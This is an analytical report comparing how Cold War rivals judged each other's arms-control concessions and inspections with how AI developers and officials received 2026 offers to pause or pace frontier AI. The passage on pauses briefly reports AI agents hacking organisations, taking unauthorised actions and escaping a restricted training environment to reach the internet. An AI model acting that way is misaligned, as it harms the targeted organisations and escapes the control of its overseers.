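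Instead, American officials found reasons to think that the Soviets had sacrificed nothing by making the cut. President Eisenhower said the Soviets were only imitating his own policy of relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. The American army had already shrunk from 1.5 million after the Korean War to 1.1 million. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that smaller Soviet forces might be more effective on a nuclear battlefield. Dulles thought military spending had become too heavy a burden for the Soviet economy.

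In November 1955, six months before the larger announcement, Dulles had said that the Soviets might cut their military spending even without a disarmament agreement. This makes his explanation more credible than if he had first offered it after the announcement. The explanation was also partly right, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did want to move money and workers into the civilian economy. But Bowen, drawing on the historian Matthew Evangelista, argues that the labour shortage was not bad enough to force the cuts, and that Khrushchev could have eased it in ways that carried less political risk.

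In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) argued that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may differ from the situation itself. His case study, Dulles, tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness or failure. Someone who treats hostile acts as proof of bad intentions and friendly acts as proof of weakness can never learn from a rival's conduct that its intentions have improved. Unlike the conservatism that Hahn and Harris describe, this habit leads people to dismiss only reassuring evidence.

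But Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower did alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union, though not until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Bowen also quotes Dulles calling the Soviets "less menacing" as Western Europe grew stronger. Dulles therefore seems to have credited the improvement to Western firmness rather than to anything the Soviets had offered.

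Soviet secrecy gave American officials a better reason for doubt. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, complained that the Soviet Union had never published detailed figures for its forces. Without a starting figure, American officials could not tell whether the 640,000 was a new cut or a correction to an old number.

Soviet documents released decades later show that the Americans were right to distrust Soviet numbers, but also that the Soviet cuts were real. Analysts had long accepted Khrushchev's 1960 statement that Soviet forces numbered 5.763 million in 1955, but the documents put the authorised strength that year at only 4.8 million. They also show that the forces shrank from 5.4 million around the time of Stalin's death to 4.4 million by January 1956, with the cuts beginning before Moscow announced any.

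Inspectors could have established all of this at the time, removing doubt about whether the cuts had happened, but they could not have shown what Moscow hoped to gain. Bowen quotes a Soviet statement that unilateral cuts would make it hard for Western governments to justify NATO to their publics. An official who believed all the figures could therefore still suspect that Moscow was trying to divide the alliance.

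Eisenhower had proposed a form of inspection in July 1955, the Open Skies plan, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviets refused, and Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, took the refusal as confirmation that they could not be trusted. But the Soviets would also have had reason to refuse if their forces were weaker than the Americans feared.

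### Believing the cut but not its permanence

In 1960 Khrushchev announced another large troop reduction, again without inspectors, and Bowen judges that the same American administration read this one correctly. He thinks it did so because officials could see Khrushchev confronting his own military to make the cut. A leader who risks his position at home gives better evidence of sincerity than one who can leave the population to bear the consequences of failure.

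Bowen tested this theory on nine Soviet gestures between 1955 and 1988. He concludes that American policymakers read five correctly and four wrongly, and three of the four misreadings date from 1955 and 1956. For the 1956 cuts, he finds only limited support for the theory. He finds more for the rival view, closer to Holsti's account, that policymakers judged the gesture by whether it fitted their existing image of the Soviet Union.

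On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw thousands of tanks from Europe. According to Savranskaya's *Bringing Down the Walls* (2014), a senior CIA analyst was testifying to a closed Senate committee as Gorbachev spoke. The analyst said people would have thought him crazy if he had predicted such cuts. He had been unable to get policymakers even to think about a unilateral cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

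Gorbachev met the American leaders about an hour later. President Reagan said he had heard a brief report of the speech and that it all sounded good to him. George H. W. Bush, who would become president in January, did not mention it. Once in office, Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union that lasted several months. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance.

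Savranskaya treats the muted response as a bad sign for quick progress. Bowen is more favourable to the Americans, finding that they saw the cuts as a genuine attempt at reassurance that required real sacrifice, but feared that Gorbachev had exposed himself to a coup by hardliners who could reverse his policies. These accounts are compatible, since Bush could have believed the offer and still seen no hurry to answer it. His silence at the meeting is therefore weak evidence of how much he valued the cuts.

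The fear of a coup was reasonable, since hardliners tried and failed to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. But doubt about whether an opposing leader will stay in power can also be a reason to respond quickly, because a successor would find it harder to rebuild scrapped tanks or tear up a signed treaty than to abandon a policy. In May 1989 Bush proposed that the two superpowers reduce their troops in Europe to equal levels, and in 1990 a treaty on conventional forces in Europe added binding limits and inspections.

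The 1988 case shows that two of the four questions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same concession. The more a concession endangers the leader who makes it, the stronger the evidence that the leader means it, but the less reason rivals have to expect it to last. A chief executive who delays a profitable AI model against investors' wishes would face the same problem. Competitors might be fully convinced of the executive's sincerity and still not delay their own models, because they expect the board to appoint someone else.

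### Two halts to nuclear testing

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. The Soviets also stopped testing in the atmosphere while the two sides negotiated a treaty.

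Kennedy was not following GRIT, Osgood's method of announced conciliatory steps, though writers often cite this exchange as support for it. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

Neither side needed inspectors to monitor tests in the atmosphere, because these release radioactive debris that other countries can detect. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

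The halt also required little sacrifice, since both countries could continue their weapons programmes underground. The *Clinton St. Quarterly* notes that neither party made a concession that would close off its future options. Khrushchev's prompt reply therefore does not show that he trusted Kennedy, because he could match the step at little risk and would know if Kennedy broke his word.

The exchange stalled by the autumn, mainly for reasons other than distrust. According to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study the magazine quotes, West Germany and other allies objected, an election year was approaching, and the Soviets had begun making their own offers. The US government had to respond to these offers or spoil the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process. A government can thus believe an offer and still reject it to avoid inviting others it does not want.

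Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing went further than Kennedy's because it also covered underground tests. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was extended several times. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda and did not join. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. That summer its scientists began setting up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign monitoring on its territory, so admitting the scientists was informative in itself.

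The stations did not change the administration's policy because they could not address its objections. Officials already had little doubt that the Soviets had stopped testing, since American instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect all but small tests there. They argued that the Soviets had given up little, having completed a round of tests just before the halt, and that the United States still needed tests to check its existing weapons and develop new ones.

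The offer won more support in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, provided that the Soviets observed the same limit and accepted monitoring. Congressional leaders dropped the provision that October, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, and it never became law. Supporters could cite the stations as proof that Moscow would allow monitoring. But the stations cannot have created most of this support, because the House had already voted in February, before the agreement with the scientists, to urge new talks on a complete test ban.

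Seismologists also gained evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of Gorbachev. The rock near Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Local measurements made to check one promise therefore helped experts settle a separate dispute about whether past Soviet tests had broken an agreed limit.

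Private records suggest that Gorbachev was serious. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and Savranskaya says the West took this as propaganda. She quotes the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. Chernyaev wrote that month that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A private diary is better evidence than a speech, though Chernyaev was an admirer. The diary also does not show whether a test ban would have been good for the United States.

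### How the INF Treaty came to include inspectors

Before 1987 the superpowers mostly checked arms control agreements from a distance, using satellites and other means of their own. When these could not distinguish a permitted weapon from a restricted one, negotiators sometimes changed what they counted. At two Soviet bases, for example, the Americans could hardly tell missiles with several warheads from the older single-warhead missiles in silos alongside them. Bowen recounts that in 1977 the Soviets agreed to count every silo at both bases as though it held a missile with several warheads. This removed the need for an inspector, but it meant that the Soviets, who had caused the uncertainty, had their single-warhead missiles there counted as restricted ones.

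The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty relied far more on inspection. It began with the zero option, an American offer in November 1981 to cancel plans to deploy new missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union removed about 1,100 missiles it already had. Thomas Graham, then a senior official in the American arms control agency, told Boston Review that the administration made the offer to make sure the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. Other officials denied this, but Richard Perle, who wrote the proposal, recalled that the defense secretary was afraid the Soviets would accept it.

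Soviet leaders who dismissed the zero option as a ploy in 1981 were therefore at least partly right about its purpose, since some of its backers hoped Moscow would refuse it. In February 1987 Gorbachev nevertheless stopped insisting that an agreement on these missiles must also restrict Reagan's planned space-based missile defences. By then the Americans could not easily withdraw the offer. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that abandoning a position they had held publicly for so long would have been "political dynamite".

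Vigil (2014) argues in *Elusive Equality* that conflicting definitions of nuclear equality had undermined earlier efforts to reach a treaty, and that Gorbachev secured the INF Treaty by giving up the pursuit of equality and making many concessions. In April 1987, for instance, he agreed to include a new shorter-range missile, the Oka, without consulting the Politburo or the military. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

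Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and the sites where it kept them, and inspectors visited the sites to check the count. Inspectors then watched the other side destroy its missiles and confirmed that the bases had closed. For 13 years, each side could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

Inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk needed monitoring because it made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. By measuring what left the factory, inspectors could check that the Soviets were not producing the banned missile disguised as the permitted one, without searching the plant itself.

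In early 1987 American negotiators first proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit suspicious sites anywhere in either country. When Moscow showed it would accept very intrusive inspection, American military services, intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. Washington dropped the proposal that August. Savranskaya describes a similar exchange at the Washington summit in December. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, offered to let inspectors count the bombs on individual bombers, and the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, declined.

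This reversal resembles the Stanford divestment experiment, in which students thought less of a plan once the university was ready to grant it, but there are simpler explanations. As long as the Soviets seemed certain to refuse, American officials could demand inspection without working out how it would affect the United States, and some may have demanded it because they expected a refusal. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement also applies, since each side had secrets unrelated to the banned missiles. Showing reactive devaluation would require evidence that officials had seriously considered the same inspections before the Soviets agreed to them, and had valued them more highly then.

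Inspection did not win over the treaty's opponents. *Boston Review* reports that the Conservative Caucus, an American pressure group, called the treaty appeasement in newspaper advertisements, and that the Republican leader in the Senate, Robert Dole, said he did not trust Gorbachev. Senators who distrusted Gorbachev could still expect inspectors to notice if he kept the missiles, and in May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with Dole in favor.

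The inspections that had satisfied the Senate in 1988 ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. Nobody knows whether continued inspections would have prevented this, especially since the treaty never allowed visits to unlisted sites.

### When suspicion of a one-sided deal was correct

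Soviet leaders discounted American offers too. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan repeatedly offered to share his missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Savranskaya quotes Gorbachev's reply that the United States would not even share milking machines. Inspection could not have made the offer more credible, because it was a promise about what some future American government would do with technology that did not yet exist.

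In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which covered long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviets suspected that the American proposals served American interests. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, shows from internal records that they were right. American negotiators said their demands would improve "strategic stability", meaning that neither side should have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. But they applied the idea mainly to the weapons the Soviet Union relied on.

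In 1980, by American estimates, land-based missiles carried 75% of the Soviet Union's long-range warheads but only 24% of the United States'. The Americans proposed separate, tighter limits on these missiles, arguing that they were especially dangerous. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the plan would wreck the structure of the Soviet forces and leave the American structure untouched. American officials privately agreed. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

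The treaty the two countries signed in July 1991 halved the number of the heaviest Soviet missiles, from 308 to 154. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads but did not count them all. An American B-52 bomber that could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles counted as carrying 10, and a bomber armed only with bombs or short-range missiles counted as a single warhead. Soviet analysts calculated that under these rules the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400. The United States won three of the five main disputes that Cameron follows through the talks, and a fourth ended in a compromise that favored it.

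Arguments about verification helped the Americans get these terms. They refused limits on cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, saying nobody could tell the nuclear ones from the conventional ones. The Soviets proposed several solutions, such as allowing the missiles only on certain types of submarine. Privately, American officials regarded the weapon as "too valuable to trade away", so solving the verification problem, though it was real, would not have produced an agreement.

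Washington also wanted to ban mobile missiles because they were hard to count. Officials privately admitted that the missiles were also hard to target. The treaty eventually allowed them if each side kept them in small areas and gave notice before dispersing them. Cameron points out that these conditions made the missiles easier to verify but also easier to track and attack. This is an example of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

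A Soviet official who called the American proposals self-serving was therefore reasoning soundly. Inspection could not have made the terms fairer, as with the freeze proposed by a stalled leader. Similarly, a competitor that suspects an AI safety rule would fall mainly on its own kind of model or hardware should examine what the rule counts and what it leaves out before asking who will check compliance.

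Gorbachev signed even though he knew how uneven the bargain was, and complained that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own. He thought small nuclear advantages were meaningless when each side could destroy the other, and he wanted to spend money on reform instead of weapons. Later he also needed Western financial help. So a recipient can be right to discount an offer heavily and still do better by accepting it.

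### Reciprocation without inspectors in 1991

In September 1991, two months after signing START, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service and destroy many of them. The announcement covered the nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, which American negotiators had refused to limit for years. Bush asked the Soviets to respond in kind but did not wait for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. None of these pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, provided for inspection.

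The coup attempt that August had changed what each side wanted. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and Cameron notes that the US government was now most immediately worried about the security of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Both governments had their own reasons to collect small, scattered weapons that a rebel unit or a new state might seize. In the formal models' terms, the payoff had changed more than the level of trust. A government that gains from removing its own weapons, whatever the other side does, can act first without knowing whether the other will follow.

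Doing without inspectors saved time. START had taken nine years to negotiate, and much of that time went on counting rules and verification. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, but when the United States later said that Russia had not carried out all of its promises, they had no agreed procedure for settling the matter.

### An inspected agreement that did not last

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. In return the other parties lifted many economic sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, checked the nuclear sites with cameras, seals and frequent visits, and could request access to other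 sites.

The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, though it twice found that Iran held slightly more heavy water, a material used in some reactors, than the agreement allowed. In April 2018 Mike Pompeo, President Trump's nominee for secretary of state, told senators that he had seen no evidence that Iran was violating the agreement. Trump withdrew from it the following month and restored the American sanctions.

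He objected mainly that some limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, that the agreement did not cover missiles, and that sanctions relief helped Iran finance armed groups abroad. Even perfect inspection could not have answered these objections, because they concerned how long the concession would last and whom it favoured, not whether Iran was cheating. An official who distrusted Iran could hold them without bias, though an official who merely disliked the agreement could also raise them.

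Inspection left a doubt about Iran's honesty unresolved. Shortly before Trump's decision, Israel published documents its agents had taken from an archive in Tehran. They described past work on nuclear weapons that Iran had denied. Critics said Iran had entered the agreement after giving a false account of that work. Defenders replied that such deception was the reason for having inspectors. The inspectors could report whether Iran was observing the limits, but three years of compliance was only weak evidence of what Iran would do once the limits expired.

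From Tehran's point of view, the American promise was the doubtful one. Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without asking Congress. The agreement let outsiders closely monitor Iran's compliance but gave nobody the power to make the United States comply. Iranian hardliners had correctly predicted that American sanctions relief would not last. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them in July 2019.

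### What these cases cannot settle

Seven cases can prove little about whether inspection makes a rival more likely to reciprocate. Monitors worked on the ground in three of them (the Soviet test halt, the INF Treaty and the Iran agreement), and the rival reciprocated in two of those three, or 67%. The count for the other four depends on whether Bush's proposal of May 1989 was a reply to Gorbachev's cuts, which is debatable. Offers without inspectors did better than those with them if it was (three of four, or 75%) and worse if it was not (two of four, or 50%).

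Historians also choose cases knowing how they ended. Most famous offers either led to a treaty or came to be seen as missed opportunities. An ambassador's private offer that the other side ignored may have left no record, and offers that officials rightly dismissed as tricks attract less interest than those they wrongly dismissed. The cases historians study may therefore make discounting look more mistaken than it usually is.

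Where inspection changed, leaders, military power and economic conditions often changed too. The INF Treaty had inspectors, unlike the troop cuts of 1956, but it was also signed by a Soviet leader who wanted to end the arms race and an American president who hated nuclear weapons. Inspection may itself have resulted from these changes, since Gorbachev admitted inspectors partly because he already meant to comply and no longer feared an attack.

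Khrushchev's cuts of 1956 and 1960 are a more informative comparison because they share most of their circumstances. The Soviet leader and the American president were the same, and there were no inspectors in either year, yet Bowen finds that Washington interpreted only the second cut correctly. Inspection therefore cannot explain the difference. Bowen attributes it to the evident resistance of the Soviet military, but four more years of dealing with Khrushchev or the death of Dulles in 1959 could also have contributed, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

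## How AI developers and governments have received each other's offers, 2025 to 2026

The evidence about how rivals received the AI offers of 2026 consists mostly of public remarks that executives and officials made within days of the offers. Historians could eventually compare Khrushchev's troop figures with Soviet documents, but the AI offers are too recent for a similar comparison.

### A conditional offer in June

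According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in a blog post on 4 June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. It added that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A promise like this requires no sacrifice until others act, so an insincere company could make it as easily as a sincere one. A rival that followed the formal models would hardly have changed its opinion of Anthropic. The demand for verification was slightly more informative, because a company that planned to cheat would have less reason to ask for checks that would also apply to itself.

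OpenAI had published its own position a day before the post appeared, arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. OpenAI therefore could not have been replying to the post, although its position looks like a rebuff.

A centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic's terms in detail. It reported the company's argument that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without making anyone safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, subject to effective verification. The centre called this reasoning pragmatic. Its summary of the terms is accurate but does not amount to accepting them, and the centre does not speak for the Chinese government.

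### Pauses that followed accidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

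The two rivals paused in the same summer, but each had its own accident to deal with, so the timing does not show that either was responding to the other.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment and reached the internet. At the end of the month, it halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The disclosures that came with these pauses also varied in how voluntary they were. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI took responsibility. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* made enquiries. A rival should give Anthropic's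 disclosure more credit than OpenAI's or Google's, since a company that expects exposure loses little by disclosing.

Few rivals commented on the pauses themselves. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in August that AI developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). These views are compatible, because a careless company might need to slow down even if humanity is in no danger. But between the two statements, the request had changed from a short pause at one company to a slowdown across the industry, which would cost Nvidia far more in sales.

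### The September essay and its endorsers

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did, but the other proposals depended on other developers and governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competitor could read this as a promise that no developer would fall behind, or as a statement that the leader would keep its lead.

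Several competitors responded warmly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea the next day. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said the shift towards safety would have a cost and would be worth it, and he pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI through his company SpaceX, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, called it a huge leap forward to get Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google to agree on anything.

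Altman's pledge on evaluators is the most informative of these endorsements because OpenAI would have to do something, and outsiders could see whether it did. Musk promised nothing, but his endorsement appeared to go against his own interest. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that in July he had said no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's. A freeze might therefore have left his own company behind. But in March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and about four months later he announced the founding of xAI. Someone who remembered that would not have expected his endorsement to slow xAI down.

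Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had held back its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Huang suggested that the alarm about AI and cyberattacks also served as a sales pitch (Hsiao, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, 2026).

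The Trump administration was hostile to the AI industry's call for regulation. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and called this "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). President Trump rejected new AI regulation within hours of the industry's call.

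### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had been making a similar argument for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile reposted from ZeroHedge, collects his statements. In May 2025 he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic exaggerated them and had an agenda. That October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked the idea, which he attributed to both Amodei and Hassabis, of an AI body modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said the self-regulation was a cover for a government agency that would test every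 model before release.

Karpf criticized Amodei's September plan because, as he read it, Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, under testing rules that Anthropic had already adopted and its competitors had not. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, also objected to a standards body that the companies would run, and suspected that Amodei might be trying to forestall government regulation.

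The vagueness of the idea probably explains much of this disagreement, although Sacks was talking about an earlier version. In September Amodei had not settled how much power the state would have, so a critic who feared government and a critic who feared corporations could each assume the arrangement they liked least. Maoz and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for peace plans. If it applied here, more exact terms should have reduced at least one of the objections. The law that Amodei proposed in November, which would let regulators block a release, was more exact and should have reassured Karpf and Ramos more than Sacks.

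Amodei has replied to the charge several times. In October 2025 he said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He has also pointed to laws in California and New York that impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, an exemption Anthropic supported. In his second essay he asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Incumbents that want to capture a regulator usually ask instead for a single national rule that overrides stricter state laws and protects them from lawsuits.

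The exemption answers the charge as it applies to startups, but not to medium-sized challengers. Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That would be about 3.3% of revenue for a company earning $600 million, but about 0.03% for one earning $60 billion. A law can therefore spare small firms and still favour the largest ones. This effect may not be large enough to motivate Anthropic, since its most dangerous competitors can all afford to comply.

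### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

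Meta and Nvidia signed it two weeks after their chief executives had belittled Amodei's proposal. Ramos had predicted something like this, writing that a government call for a slowdown would dispel the mistrust that an industry initiative might create. In Maoz's 1999 experiment, too, an appeal from American officials did better than the same appeal from one of the parties.

The comparison is loose, however, because both the sponsor and the terms changed. Amodei says that the Accord's recommendations included steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it did not require a slowdown, which Zuckerberg had opposed. A president is also harder to refuse than a competitor. Meta and Nvidia may have signed because the Accord required less of them, rather than because they trusted its sponsor more.

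### Two essays on 30 November

In September, critics pointed out that nobody was delaying anything. TechRadar observed that no company backing the essay had named a model it would hold back, and that "pacing" could mean almost anything without specific dates.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay and a 14-day waiting period. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Amodei asked Congress to make the waiting period law and lengthen it to between 60 and 90 days.

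A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The company suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Without those details, a rival cannot judge the offer's value with any confidence, even if it trusts OpenAI completely.

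OpenAI also said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's argument that the industry needs common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. Both companies were therefore asking rivals for much the same thing on the same day, but neither is known to have offered to match the other's specific restraint.

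Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have replied publicly to either essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another ZeroHedge repost. Google was therefore releasing models quickly during the weeks when Anthropic was holding back, but these releases came before the offer, so they do not show that Google rejected it.

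Nvidia and its allies defended open models, which anyone may download and adapt. In a statement reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, Huang said America must win the global AI competition and that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies". He accepted that both open and closed models need rigorous evaluation and safeguards. In the same week, Nvidia announced a new open model, Nemotron 4 Super, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Nvidia is developing the model with partners including the French company Mistral and plans to release it in 2027. It also announced tools for testing models for risks.

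Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club" behind them. He also complained that Amodei spent pages on keeping AI under control and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down. Argil does not compete to build the largest models, so Le Pogam was speaking more as a possible customer or future entrant than as a rival.

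Commenters on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers care about AI safety, discussed whether the pause was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might just have finished a round of initial training and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. Afterimage doubted that the company would fake a pause, because it would lose its reputation for a very minor gain, but thought the gain might be worth it in the last few months before a developer reached superintelligence. If he is right, a pause is most believable when the stakes are low, which was Wheeler's complaint about small conciliatory steps in general.

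### Which doubts rivals raised

The table sorts the recorded objections by the four questions, with a fifth row for people who thought the restraint was unnecessary no matter who offered it. Some critics appear more than once.

| Doubt | Rivals, suppliers and officials | Outside commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Was it done? | None on record | Archimedes, on the November delay |
| Did it cost anything? | None on record | TechRadar, on the September essay; Archimedes |
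| Whom does it favour? | Sacks; Vance; Huang | Karpf; Ramos; Le Pogam |
| Will it last? | None on record | Karpf, who expected Anthropic to revise its proposals once they got in its way |
| Is it needed at all? | Zuckerberg; Huang; Trump | A Surfshark engineer quoted by TechRadar, who called the threat fictional |

Rivals and officials mostly asked whom an offer favoured, or denied that anyone needed to slow down. Those who asked whether Anthropic had really done anything were mostly outsiders. The intended recipients did not publicly voice the doubts that inspection would have addressed, though they may have held them privately. It is also easier to accuse a rival of self-interest than to claim that its pause is fake, because the accusation requires no evidence about the rival's computers.

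Olson reports that industry sceptics considered METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, unacceptable to competitors because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. They raised this objection before any inspection had taken place.

The bottom row matters when measuring discounting, because someone who thinks a slowdown is harmful would reject the same offer from a neutral party. We therefore can't tell from their rejection whether they discount a rival's offers. Trump and Zuckerberg may belong in this group. Huang belongs in it at least partly, since Nvidia sells fewer chips if its customers train fewer models.

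Several critics also believed Amodei. Karpf thought his concern was genuine. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, called him surely sincere, though he added that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business in the long run. Baker objected because he did not want a few humans in control of intelligence. A signal that required more sacrifice from Amodei could have done little to persuade either critic, because both already believed he was sincere.

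### Concessions made by regulators

Developers discount concessions that officials make. For example, legislators meant the $500 million revenue threshold to relieve small companies, but Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute whether it frees them from heavier compliance burdens. He concludes that policymakers should look more at what companies experience than at what a bill says.

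The startups could have good reasons to doubt the exemption. A small company that sells to a large one may have to supply the documents its customer needs, and a company that hopes to grow must plan for crossing the threshold. If these are their reasons, they doubt the exemption's value, which can be tested by measuring compliance costs. But they could also make the same complaint because they dislike regulators in general, and nobody seems to have compared their cost estimates with their financial accounts.

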